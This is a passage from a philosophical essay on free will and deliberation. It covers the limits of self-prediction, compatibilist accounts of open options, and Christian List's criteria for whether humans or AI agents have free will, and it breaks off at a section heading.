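The contrarian answers each question with the opposite of the answer in bold, so it disagrees with the first decider about the first question, with the second about the second, and so on down the table. Because the table includes every decider that meets the time limit, the contrarian can't meet it. But if someone had a method for forecasting any decider's answer within the limit, the contrarian could meet the limit by using that method and reversing the result, which takes almost no extra time. No such method can exist, then, and any general way of forecasting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves take.

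The result is stronger if deciders have unlimited time, because no program can then work out, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will ever reach an answer. Lloyd grants that this may matter little in practice, which is why he added the version with a time limit. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) makes the related argument that a reasoning program cannot in general compute how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate, even in a deterministic environment.

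Lloyd concludes that most people regard themselves as having free will because, in general, they can't know what they will decide without going through the decision or something at least as laborious. He needs the qualifier "in general" because the proof rules out a fast method that works for every decider, but not a fast way to forecast one familiar person. Lloyd gives the example of a restaurant where he studied the menu at length and felt that anything was possible, but always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, exactly as his wife knew he would.

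Ignorance of the future is not enough to produce a feeling of freedom. People can't foresee most of their headaches, but they don't feel free to have them or not. The planning account may explain why, since people don't plan to have headaches.

### Unpredictable is not undetermined

Izolda Takács draws a much stronger conclusion from these limits, arguing that determinism contradicts itself because a predictor inside the world can't correctly predict itself. But determinism is only the claim that the past and the laws of nature fix what happens next. It doesn't follow that anyone in the world can work out the result and announce it without affecting it. The contrarian robot's program fails even though everything the robot does follows from its wiring.

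The definition of autonomy in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) implies that there is at least one question about what an autonomous agent will ever do that no general method can answer. But such questions have no time limit. If the agent and its surroundings are a deterministic program, a computer can still find out what the agent will do in the next minute by running the program that far.

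Predictability doesn't imply determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* points out that systems governed by chance can be easy to predict in some respects. Free will doesn't obviously require unpredictability either. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that a person's choice of a non-alcoholic drink is still up to him when his friends can predict it.

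Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, suggested that human will appears free because nobody can work out what a brain will do without following its computation in full. Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will that appears free may not be free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, agree that this is a gap and illustrate it with a cook named John. One evening, a computer locked in a safe starts simulating John and his apartment, and it correctly works out that he makes an omelette for breakfast. Krumm and Müller argue that whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast can't affect whether John chose freely, because in both cases it reached his decision without him.

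Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife to get the right answer. If every successful simulation must do this, then those thoughts are in a sense the source of the omelette even inside the safe. They conjecture that something like this is true of most computations, but have not proved it.

### Porridge or prunes

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay thought the important limit applies to forecasts we are told. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines an observer who knows everything about your brain and is about to tell you whether you will have porridge or prunes for breakfast. Hearing the forecast changes your brain, so it is no longer in the state the observer based the forecast on. If he tries to allow for the effect of telling you, he must also allow for the effect of that allowance,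 and so on without end. MacKay concludes that no observer could offer you a forecast of your choice without fear of contradiction, even if your brain were fully determined. He admits that the observer could still forecast correctly if he kept quiet.

The regress is less of an obstacle than MacKay suggests. If you are determined, the observer can work out what you would do after hearing each forecast and look for one that would come true. With two breakfasts there are four possibilities:

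| If you hear "porridge" | If you hear "prunes" | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| You take porridge | You take prunes | Either |
| You take porridge | You take porridge | "Porridge" |
| You take prunes | You take prunes | "Prunes" |
| You take prunes | You take porridge | Neither |

The last row, where you behave like the contrarian robot, is the only one in which every announced forecast must fail. Someone who loves porridge and doesn't mind being predictable can hear the correct forecast that she will eat porridge and still eat it.

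MacKay's later versions are more careful. MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, uses "unconditional assent" to mean assent that a person is logically committed to once she accepts the theory and data behind a claim. Astronomers can ask for this when they predict an eclipse, since what people think of the prediction won't affect the eclipse. MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, writes about two people in conversation, each of whom keeps a picture of the other's thinking. He argues that no completely detailed description of their shared future could be inevitably true for either of them, because it would have to include what each of them thinks, which could depend on what they made of the description. This is plausible for a complete description of someone's brain, but a forecast of what she will eat for breakfast leaves out nearly all of that detail, so it can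 stay true after she hears it.

MacKay also held that the freedom people feel in choosing is their power to prove wrong anyone who tells them what they will choose. He used the same test to separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones, such as a sneeze that is well under way. But an insomniac might lie awake if told she would soon be asleep, and fall asleep if told she wouldn't. Both predictions would be wrong, yet her falling asleep isn't voluntary.

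*A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* describes an agent that values its independence and sets itself challenges, and so builds up a record of being able to do otherwise. This record could give a determined agent good evidence that it has a range of abilities. It couldn't show that the agent could have acted differently on any one occasion with everything the same, because the agent's other actions took place at other times and under different conditions.

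### Expecting to notice every cause

Planning and the limits of self-prediction can explain why a determined agent would regard its options as open and its decision as unknown. They don't yet explain why it would go on to believe that nothing determined the decision. In his book *Bound*, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shaun Nichols traces disputes about free will to the psychological origins of people's intuitions. His explanation of the belief in undetermined choice is roughly that people reason like this:

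1. When I examine my choice, I don't find causes that determined it.
2. If there were such causes, I would have found them.
3. So nothing determined my choice.

Spinoza's diagnosis lacked the second step, which explains why people draw this conclusion about their choices but not about their headaches. They don't expect to find the causes of a headache by introspection.

The strength of this reasoning depends on how likely people are to notice such causes. Suppose the donor initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that something determined her choice. If she would notice determining causes 95 percent of the time, finding none should lower that chance to about 5 percent. If she would notice them only 2 percent of the time, it should fall only to about 49 percent. A detection rate of 2 percent is much more realistic than 95 percent, given the shoppers who never suspected that the position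 of the stockings had influenced them.

Nichols claims that if people do reach the belief by this route, scientific evidence of unconscious influences removes their justification for it. O'Connor doubts that they do. He thinks belief in freedom is widespread, if not universal, and that holding people accountable is probably too deeply rooted in human psychology to depend on such an inference. He may be right about belief in freedom, but Nichols is explaining the more specific belief that choices are undetermined, which only about a third of people in the student survey clearly expressed. *Thinking reasonably about indeterministic choice beliefs* argues that explanations based on introspection have failed and proposes "reasons-based" ones instead, which would still explain the belief without justifying it.

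Deery traces the belief instead to the way people simulate possible futures, so his account doesn't require them to assume that they notice every cause. The robot near the cliff shows how such a simulation could make a choice seem undetermined. When it simulates going left, it supposes that it goes left and calculates what happens next, without simulating anything that would cause it to go left. If people imagine their options in a similar way, each imagined act will seem to start a new chain of events, and they could easily mistake this feature of the simulation for a fact about the act.

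### Two robots that give the same report

Suppose an engineer builds a second robot that plans like the first, except that when two options score almost equally, a decaying atom settles which one it takes. Before a close decision, each robot marks two moves as reachable and reports that it could make either. If this means that it could make either with everything up to that moment exactly the same, only the second robot is right. But the second robot gives its report because it has marked both moves as reachable, and it would give the same report without the atom.

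These explanations are therefore undercutting defeaters. If people are like the robots, their reports are not evidence that their choices are undetermined, though some of those choices might be. Not every explanation of a belief has this effect. The explanation of a woman's belief that there is an apple in front of her, for example, includes the apple, so it doesn't undercut her belief.

The reports are much more reliable on the conditional reading. If someone welded the first robot's wheels so that it couldn't turn left, a well-designed planner would remove left from its list of options, and the robot would stop reporting that it could go left. So its report that it could go left if it chose to depends on whether it could. The same explanation undercuts the libertarian reading of "I could have done either" and supports the compatibilist one.

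The experience of choosing can't settle which sense of being able to choose matters for free will. McCarthy calls the ability to compare options and choose the best one a simple form of free will. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) explains the feeling of free will in much the same way, as a person's conscious knowledge that they can work out the consequences of different actions and choose what suits them best. But it defines free will itself as the ability to make a decision that violates the laws of physics, and concludes that nobody has it. Lloyd says compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them to explain its central illusion.

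### Marking an option and feeling free

A critic can object that none of this explains a feeling. McCarthy says that when a person or machine tells someone about its choices, or considers them privately, this report "constitutes the human sensation" of free will. He gives no argument for this large claim. A line of code can print "I could go left", and we have no reason to think the printing feels like anything. McCarthy also says that chess programs have simple free will but are not conscious of having it, so even on his view, marking options is not enough for the feeling.

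Lloyd's proposed test has a similar gap. It consists of four questions that a system asks itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

According to Lloyd, a system that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system meets the conditions, allowing for some difference in memory, but that meeting them doesn't imply consciousness. If so, the test doesn't identify which systems feel free. It isn't even clear that an operating system has beliefs about its freedom, as opposed to records of how much memory it has allocated.

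The objection succeeds against the claim that planning explains why choosing feels like anything at all, but it does much less to restore the feeling as evidence against determinism. There is no agreed explanation of why seeing red feels like anything, yet scientists can still explain why a particular object looks red, or why a stick in water looks bent. Similarly, the planning account assumes that people have experiences and is meant to explain why the experience of choosing presents several options as open. A libertarian has to make the same assumption, because an undetermined event in the brain is no easier to connect with a feeling than a determined one.

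The critic could instead deny that human planning shapes the feeling at all, which experiments could test. If the account is right, people should stop feeling able to take an option when they learn that they can't carry it out, but still feel able to take it when only their own preferences stop them. The charity experiment fits the second prediction, since most people felt able to choose a tree over the children with cancer.

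## Must anyone who deliberates assume that they are free?

Perhaps people have to assume that they are free in order to choose, rather than observing their freedom. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that reason must regard itself as the author of its own principles, independent of outside influences. If the donor thought that a stranger was dictating her conclusions about trees, she could hardly treat them as her own judgements. Kant inferred that a rational being can have a will of its own only "under the idea of freedom".

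Many philosophers, according to Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, take this kind of freedom to require undetermined choices. Peter van Inwagen's version of the argument starts from what people believe when they deliberate. He holds that if someone deliberates about whether to do A or B, her behaviour shows that she believes she can do A and believes she can do B. This seems to cause trouble for determinists:

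1. Anyone who deliberates between two acts believes that she can do either.
2. If determinism is true, she can do only one of them.
3. So a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs.

Van Inwagen concludes that anyone who rejects free will faces "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

Compatibilists deny step 2. A compatibilist who is a determinist can therefore believe without contradiction that she can do either act. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that her beliefs would be consistent even if compatibilism were false, since a reasonable person can be wrong about a philosophical theory. The more difficult case is someone who, like a hard determinist, believes she never has more than one real option.

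Determinists still make everyday decisions. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, reports that he chose his clothes one morning while believing that causes beyond his control determined all his actions. He is more certain that he did this than he is of any philosophical argument that he couldn't have done it rationally. Van Inwagen accepts that determinists make such choices, but he thinks they contradict themselves when they do. To answer him, determinists need to explain what a deliberator assumes, if not that her choice is undetermined.

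### The hiker's answers

Kapitan imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path while a companion questions him. The hiker says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that he can't yet tell which one he will take. He isn't aware of anything that will cause him to choose one of them, and "as far as I can tell" it is entirely up to him. From these answers Kapitan develops the view that a person regards an act as open if he assumes two things:

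- He would do it if he chose to, and otherwise he wouldn't.
- Nothing he believes settles whether he will do it.

The first assumption is not enough by itself. Nadia goes into an ice cream shop knowing that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But chocolate gives her a horrible rash, she dislikes the taste, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is not an open option for her, because her beliefs already settle the matter.

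The second assumption concerns what a person thinks he believes, which may leave out something he has forgotten. Mr Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. Shortly before three, busy with work, he forgets and starts wondering whether to play golf. His earlier decision still stands, since he will accept it at once when his secretary reminds him, but for the moment playing golf seems open to him.

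A determinist can make both assumptions. He believes that something determines which path he will take, without believing that something determines him to take the left path in particular. Similarly, someone who knows that a lottery draw has taken place, but hasn't heard the result, believes that the winner is settled without believing of any particular ticket that it won. Kapitan suspects that the opposing view is appealing partly because people confuse not believing that anything determines their choice with believing that nothing does. This is close to Horgan's distinction between an experience that leaves out the causes of a choice and one that presents the choice as uncaused.

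To test the two views, Kapitan has an astrologer tell Nadia that it is already determined that she won't choose a particular one of the 32 remaining flavours. She believes this but doesn't know which one. If deliberating required her to think it undetermined whether she would choose each flavour, she would have to go without ice cream, which seems unreasonable. She still has preferences, she will get only the flavour she chooses, and thinking about it is the best way to choose well. Kapitan holds that all this would remain true even if she believed that her whole choice was determined.

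### Two doors, one of them locked

Van Inwagen describes a case in which uncertainty isn't enough for deliberation. A woman is in a room with two doors. She believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but she doesn't know which is which. She can deliberate about which door to try first, but she doesn't seem able to deliberate about which door to leave by, even though her beliefs don't settle which one it will be. A hard determinist might seem to be in the same position whenever she chooses, since she thinks that only one of her options is open and doesn't know which.

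Derk Pereboom answers with two conditions on rational deliberation, which Caruso adopts:

1. **Openness.** The person is not certain that she will do the act or that she won't, and she does not believe that doing it is inconsistent with anything she is treating as settled.
2. **Efficacy.** She believes that if her deliberation led her to judge the act best, then under normal conditions she would do it on that basis.

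The woman in van Inwagen's room meets the first condition but not the second. A determinist in a room with two unlocked doors meets both:

| | One door locked, she doesn't know which | Both doors unlocked, she believes in determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Does she know which door she will leave by? | No | No |
| If she judged the left door best, would she leave by it? | Only if it is the unlocked one | Yes |
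| If she judged the right door best, would she leave by it? | Only if it is the unlocked one | Yes |
| Can she deliberate about which door to leave by? | No | Yes |

A lock would stop the woman after she had made up her mind. But the causes a determinist believes in work through her deliberation, so she has no reason to expect them to stop her from doing what she decides.

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, a 2019 article, argues that Pereboom's account still fails to explain why deliberation would be irrational in one kind of case and acceptable in the other. Yishai Cohen tried to show the same thing in 2018 with the example of Betty, who meets both of Pereboom's conditions. Betty can press one button to receive $1,000 or another to send the money to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have already picked a button by coin toss, and that they will make her slightly more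 or less selfish as she deliberates so that she presses it. She doesn't know which button they picked.

Cohen thinks that Betty can't rationally deliberate about which button to press, just as Alex, who is watching billiards on television, can't deliberate about whether to let a ball go in. He then substitutes programming at the start of Betty's life for the scientists' interference, then her upbringing, and finally ordinary determinism. He sees no relevant difference between these cases, so he concludes that a determinist can't rationally deliberate either.

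Caruso replies that Alex has no effect on the ball, whereas whatever determines which button Betty presses does so through her own decision. He therefore thinks Betty can deliberate in all four cases. This answers the comparison with Alex well, but Betty's first case is still troubling, because she believes that a coin, and not anything about Oxfam or her debts, has settled what she will decide. An ordinary determinist, by contrast, can expect the merits of her options to be among the causes of what she does, which gives her a good reason to think about them.

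Chevarie-Cossette raises a different objection, about deciding. Skye, who believes that she never has more than one real option, is choosing between a run and a swim. When she decides to run, a moment passes before she concludes that she will run. During that moment, she has decided to do something that, as far as she knows, she can't do. If she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects for a week that she won't go, the problem lasts all week, because she believes that she can't go if she won't. Someone who believes in alternatives could also suspect that she won't go, but still think that she *can*.

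Skye's best reply is that she means something unusual by "can't". A closed road to her mother's house would make her plan fail however firmly she stuck to it. But if she can't go only because something determines her to change her mind, the plan would work as long as she stuck to it. Deciding to do the impossible is pointless because the decision would have no effect, and Skye doesn't think her decision is like that. Chevarie-Cossette makes an exception for anyone who understands "can" conditionally, though he adds that they would then have to give up scepticism about alternatives. Skye could answer that she is sceptical only about alternatives in the stricter sense.

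### Can a chooser give odds on her own choice?

Pereboom's first condition rules out certainty, but it would let the donor think she was 70 percent likely to give to the chestnut. Isaac Levi rejects even this in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. He and Wolfgang Spohn hold that people should not assign any probability to the options they are currently choosing between. On their view, a dieter deciding whether to buy a packet of biscuits today can still estimate how likely she is to eat it next week, because she is not yet choosing whether to eat it.

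Rabinowicz explains in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that one of their arguments relies on a link between probability and betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Someone who would pay up to 50 cents for it apparently thinks heads is 50 percent likely, and she should be willing to pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads.

Now suppose the ticket pays if the donor gives to the chestnut. Say that giving to the elm is worth 30 cents more to her, so without a ticket she would choose the elm. With a $1 ticket, she can give up that 30 cents of value and collect the dollar, so she should pay up to 70 cents for the ticket. She should likewise pay up to $99.70 for a ticket that pays $100. Each price is the payout minus the 30 cents it takes to change her mind. If the prices measured probabilities instead, she would be 70 percent confident of giving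 to the chestnut in the first case and 99.7 percent confident in the second.

This shows that bets are a bad way to measure her confidence, but she may still have some, just as tea still has a temperature when a thermometer heats it and gives the wrong reading. Levi and Spohn also argue that the probabilities would be useless. The donor needs to compare what would follow from each gift, and being likely to choose a gift doesn't make it better.

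In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects both arguments and suggests several roles such probabilities could play in a theory of choice. The decision theorist James Joyce accepts that they don't help to justify a choice but thinks they are needed to explain how deliberation leads to action. He holds that people's beliefs about their own decisions are self-fulfilling, so when the donor becomes confident that she will give to the elm, her confidence helps cause her to give.

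Some of this dispute may be about words. Liu and Price argue that Joyce and his opponents largely agree once they settle what they mean by "belief", "intention" and "prediction". If a friend asks the donor which charity she will choose, she normally answers by considering which one to choose, not by studying her past donations. Whether her answer counts as a prediction or an intention is partly a matter of definition. Vavova thinks a real puzzle remains about how people should treat evidence of what they are likely to do. A smoker who has failed to quit ten times has good evidence that she will fail again, but if she treats that evidence as settling the question, she is no longer deciding whether to quit.

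Neither side's position implies that choices are undetermined. If Levi and Spohn are right, the donor has no probability for her own gift, but her sister might still predict it very accurately. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that nobody, including an outside observer, can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and even if she doesn't choose at random. As the diagonal argument showed, fully determined deciders can also be impossible to predict by any general method.

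### Why Jack doesn't hire the limousine

Deliberation may involve a subtler assumption, that choices have effects but no causes. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes Jack, who is poor and can go to town by bus for £2 or by chauffeured limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. Someone might therefore advise him to hire it, on the grounds that he would then be immensely rich. The advice is absurd because it depends on reasoning backwards from the choice to what might have caused it. People who weigh their options reason forwards to the effects of each choice and ignore what would have caused it, as if the choice came into the world from outside.

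Yet choices do have causes. Jack takes the bus because he knows how much money he has. Schwarz sharpens the puzzle with Jocasta, who believes that certain deterministic laws govern the universe. Someone asks her whether they do, and she wants only to tell the truth. Obviously she should say yes. But to explain why, we have to compare this with what would have happened if she had said no, and the laws together with the actual past guarantee that she says yes. We therefore have to imagine one of two changes:

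- The laws are different. Then "no" would have been true, so it would have served her aim just as well.
- The laws are the same but the past is different. Then the problem returns if someone asks her about a past event that would have been different. Here too, "no" would have been true.

We want to keep both the laws and the past fixed and change only her answer, which is just what determinism doesn't allow.

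To explain why people think this way, Schwarz considers how to design a robot that chooses between motor commands. One command, X2, normally raises the robot's left arm. The robot's database should record what X2 tends to do, including that the arm will press against a wall if one is in the way. It should not record what would have caused the robot to choose X2. With that information, the robot might choose X2 because it prefers the past that usually comes before X2, even though its choice can't change the past. Schwarz suspects that people evolved to work in roughly this way. He concludes that they are "implicitly committed to a libertarian picture of agency", but he has no hope that the picture is true.

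This explains why a good planner, like the robot near the cliff, would imagine its moves without their causes. But Schwarz's conclusion about a libertarian commitment seems too strong. By his own description, the database contains nothing about where the commands come from, so the robot could also store the belief that its choices have causes, as Jocasta does, without contradicting its list of commands and effects.

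### Taking action as the starting point

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor accepts that deliberators assume a kind of freedom and tries to build an account of physics on it. Her account starts with an agent that can observe and act, and explains what scientific claims mean by how such an agent could show them to be false. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The agent can falsify "I will take action A" at will, by doing B. So this statement can't be a law for the agent. The same goes for "I will do whatever this program outputs", if the agent can run the program first and then do something else.
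2. "If I do A, I will observe O" can be a law. The agent tests it by doing A and looking.
3. Causal claims about other things work in the same way. An agent that is able to strike a match can test the claim that the match will light if struck. An agent that can drop an object from various heights in front of a camera can test whether it falls as the law of gravity says.
4. The agent can also test whether it runs on a particular computer. It doesn't if it ever observes or does one thing while the computer's records show another.

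The first and last steps seem to conflict. If a deterministic program fixes what the computer does, the agent could apparently work out its own next action and then do the opposite. Taylor answers that it can't work this out in time. The agent runs on that same computer, so running the program step by step to find out what the computer does at noon would take until after noon. A faster machine outside could send the agent a forecast, but the forecast would be one of the computer's inputs, so it would have to be selected before the machine had determined how the computer would respond. The agent can therefore believe both that it has several options and that a deterministic computer carries out all its thinking.

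This usefully shows that the two beliefs can go together, but the first step proves less than it may seem to. A fully determined agent can also falsify forecasts of its own actions, as the contrarian robot showed. And a porridge lover who hears that she will have porridge, and then has it, could have falsified the forecast only in the sense that she would have if she had wanted to. Taylor openly assumes that the agent is able to act, so her account can't be evidence that anyone has more than this conditional ability.

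*Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics* accepts the testing of theories as a starting point but denies that testing requires freedom. Agents in a determined universe can drop a heavy weight and a light one, see them land together, and so refute the theory that heavier things fall faster. To discuss tests that nobody carries out, people need counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false". They can make such a claim without also claiming that they could have run the experiment.

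Taylor replies that the two ways of speaking seem equivalent, and that theories disagree only if they would predict different things in some possible situation. If one theory is that all swans are white and another is that a certain lake has black ones, we decide between them by choosing to look in that lake. The critic agrees that comparing theories requires possible situations but sees no conflict with determinism, since people can consider what an experiment would have shown even if nobody could have run it.

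The critic has the stronger argument here. The tides would be much smaller if the Moon disappeared, and physicists have excellent reasons to believe this although nobody can remove the Moon. Experiments helped them learn how gravity works, but that shows how people learn about causes, not what causes are. Still, Jocasta's case shows how hard it is to say what would have happened if a determined agent had acted differently, and anyone who, like the critic, relies on counterfactuals instead of freedom has to solve that problem.

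### From having to assume it to its being true

Even if Kant's followers are right that nobody can deliberate without assuming that her choice is undetermined, it wouldn't follow that any choice is undetermined. Hector-Neri Castañeda thought that practical thinking rests on this assumption, but he allowed that it might be an illusion. In that case, he wrote, "the universe is ugly", because people have to presuppose a falsehood in order to act.

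Chevarie-Cossette gives an example of someone assuming something without believing it. James takes Oxford Street to work on the assumption that it isn't blocked. He has no belief about whether it is, but he has to assume something to plan his route. His need for this assumption isn't evidence about the traffic. Similarly, if people must assume that they are free in order to deliberate, they must assume it even in a determined world, so their assumption isn't evidence about whether their world is determined.

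Some philosophers have tried to close this gap. Panagiotou concedes that, within Kant's framework, such arguments describe how the mind must conceive of the world, not how the world is. To remedy this, Panagiotou proposes a rationalist theory on which reason can justify beliefs about the world independently of experience. Anyone who accepts this theory would still need to show that reason supports the belief in undetermined choice, and not just the more modest assumptions that Kapitan describes.

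Goff, in *Panpsychism and Free Will*, sketches a bolder argument. It starts from E. J. Lowe's claim that if prior causes produce all our decisions, reasons have no part in explaining what we do. Lowe concluded that anyone who believes that people respond to reasons is committed to libertarian agent causation. A determinist might answer that perhaps people don't respond to reasons. Goff suggests that she could then be accused of a double standard, because scientists also rely on assumptions they can't prove, such as that there is an external world and that careful use of the senses reveals it. She would have to explain why scientists may assume that observation works if nobody may assume that deliberation does.

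The charge is fair against someone who would give up deliberation to save determinism. But compatibilists don't think deliberation requires undetermined choices, so they can trust it as much as they trust their senses. Reasons may also still play a role in choices that have causes. Chocolate gives Nadia a rash, which is a good reason for her to avoid it, and she avoids it because past rashes caused her to learn this.

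Accounts of this kind trace the apparent freedom of deliberation to what people don't know. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that they can either explain an illusion of freedom or describe real freedom, much as Lloyd said of his own results. Kapitan favours the second use. He thinks the hiker's experience may justify the hiker in saying that he is free as far as he can tell, since he can detect for himself that nothing he believes settles which path he will take. It can't justify him in saying that he is free relative to all past and present conditions, even if he is.

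## What would any system need in order to be an agent with free will?

The hiker at the fork can consult his own beliefs, but an observer can't look into his mind. To find out whether he is free, she needs criteria she can apply from outside. With good criteria, she should also be able to judge whether a squirrel or a robot is free.

Engineers use the word "agent" loosely, so calling a system an agent doesn't settle whether it has free will. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) define agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and observe that AI systems increasingly exercise some degree of it. A typical AI agent today combines a large language model, which is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, with a memory, a planning routine and tools. It can act upon the world by running code or sending emails,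 whether or not it chooses freely to do so.

### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List sets out a checklist in *Can AI systems have free will?* that he applies to people, animals and machines alike. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it has:

- intentional agency, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires
- alternative possibilities, meaning that there are different courses of action it could take
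- causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, so the first condition doesn't require feelings. He thinks companies and other organised groups arguably meet all three conditions too.

To decide whether a system meets these requirements, List asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to think so. He adapts this test from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining what something does by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List imagines asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to take him to King's Cross, and arriving both times. To explain this in purely physical terms, we would have to trace the processes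 in two brains and two cars, and it would be very hard to see what the journeys had in common. In intentional terms, we need only say that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

Such explanations assume that an agent has several options, considers them in light of its goals and picks one. When political scientists explain a vote by the voter's preferences, for example, they assume that she could have voted for another party. List infers that if we need such explanations, we should accept that agents have the alternatives these explanations assume.

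List departs from Dennett in two ways. Dennett held that anything we can "usefully and voluminously" predict from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system, which makes agency seem to depend on the observer. List instead treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. List also insists that free will requires alternative possibilities, which Dennett sometimes thought unnecessary. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which Luther was not prepared to do.

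List wants his test to exclude simple devices. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder, but a mechanical explanation works just as well and is simpler. He says the same of a chess computer, which we can describe as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, but McCarthy credited chess programs with a simple kind of free will. List's verdict is less convincing for the chess computer than for the thermostat, because nobody can write out a good chess program's rule position by position, and the best way to guess its next move is to assume that it is trying to win. List concedes that if we can't state the rule without mentioning the program's goal, we may not have eliminated choice.

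A lot therefore depends on how much better the intentional explanation has to be. In an earlier draft of *Can AI systems have free will?*, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to see a system as a choosing agent. In the later version, List asks for good explanatory reasons to see it that way. This sounds easier to satisfy, but List still doesn't attribute free will to a system unless the intentional explanation is clearly better.

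A critic may object that this makes freedom depend on how clever the observer is, since a being that could follow every particle could predict people without the intentional stance. List can answer that a system doesn't lose its freedom when someone builds a faster computer, because explanatory success is only evidence of freedom. The taxi example suggests another answer, which is that a being that calculated both journeys particle by particle would still miss something true about them if it didn't notice that both drivers were going where the passenger had asked.

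### What it takes for an intention to make the difference

Causal control needs more explanation, because a critic can say that neurons moved the donor's finger and her intention contributed nothing. List replies that a cause is whatever systematically makes a difference to its effect. On this account, the donor's intention to give to the chestnut caused her click if two claims are true:

1. If she had not had the intention, she would not have clicked on the chestnut.
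2. If she had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would also have clicked on the chestnut.

The exact state of her neurons fails the first test. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, her brain would not have been in that exact state, but she would still have had the intention and clicked on the chestnut. So her intention, rather than the exact neural state, makes the difference.

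*Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) explains why brains work this way. A neuron typically fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, and their exact timing usually doesn't matter, so many different patterns of signals have the same effect.

This is a good answer to the example of the opera singer whose high note shattered a glass. The glass would still have broken if she had sung a different word at the same pitch, so the word's meaning made no difference. What the donor intended did make a difference, because she would have clicked on a different button if she had intended to give to the elm.

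However, *Can Physics Make Us Free?* (2017) objects that accounts of this kind show only that the will is effective, not that it is free. Incompatibilists accept that people act on their decisions but doubt that anyone in a determined world could have decided differently, so List still has to show that people have real alternatives.

### Four microstates and two levels

List argues that they do, even if physics is deterministic, because a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. For example, a robot might have only four exact physical states, or microstates, called a, b, c and d. A fixed law takes a to c and b to d. In both a and b, the robot is at a fork, has the same beliefs and goals, and hasn't yet chosen, so a and b realise a single agent-level state. The robot is going left in c and right in d.

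| Microstate now | Agent-level state now | Next microstate | Next agent-level state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | At the fork, undecided | c | Going left |
| b | At the fork, undecided | d | Going right |

Anyone who knows the robot's microstate can work out what it will do. But its agent-level state can lead to going left or going right, so both are possible at that level. List holds that we should judge what an agent can do at the level of the sciences that explain choices, not at the level of particles.

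If List is right, "I could have done either" has a third reading, besides the conditional one and the stricter one that holds everything fixed. On this reading, the donor could have given to the elm with the same beliefs, desires and surroundings, but with her neurons in a slightly different state.

In *Once more* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne rejects List's argument. He points out that a person about to choose is in only one physical state, and that this state has only one future, apart from quantum effects that give her no control. A robot in state a will go left, and it can't go right just because a robot in state b would. A related objection is that both paths are open only in the sense that someone who doesn't know the robot's microstate can't tell which one it will take.

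List has three replies:

- The objection repeats what he already accepts, that the microstate fixes what happens. His claim is that the agent-level state doesn't.
- We should count as real whatever the best theories at each level need, as long as it doesn't conflict with the rest of science. Unemployment is real, although nobody will find it in quantum mechanics.
- There may be no bottom level. List and Marcus Pivato showed that a world could, without contradiction, have endless levels that are alternately deterministic and indeterministic. In such a world it would make no sense to ask which of the two it really was.

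The first reply is correct, and it shows that Coyne is wrong to call List a dualist, since List agrees that the physical state fixes everything else. But it doesn't show that openness at the agent's level is the kind that matters for freedom.

This doubt arises with real AI agents. Engineers can start two copies of an agent with the same instructions, memory and goals but different seeds, the numbers from which a program generates apparently random ones. One copy may then go left and the other right. The seeds play the same role as a and b, so the agent-level state leaves both moves open, but few people would call either copy free for that reason. List would agree, because he distinguishes randomness from having options and says that theories of choice describe agents as choosing between options, not as randomising devices.

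But once List separates the two, it is unclear what the argument about levels contributes. He dislikes alcoholic drinks and predictably orders something else, yet he says he could have ordered one. If every microstate in which he has that dislike leads to a soft drink, his agent-level state doesn't branch, and he has no alternative under the model. If some rare microstate leads to wine, he has an alternative, but only because of a quirk in his neurons that has nothing to do with his reasons. In both cases, wine seems to be an option because a waiter would bring it if he ordered it, and compatibilists can say that without appealing to levels.

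### Settling what was not yet settled
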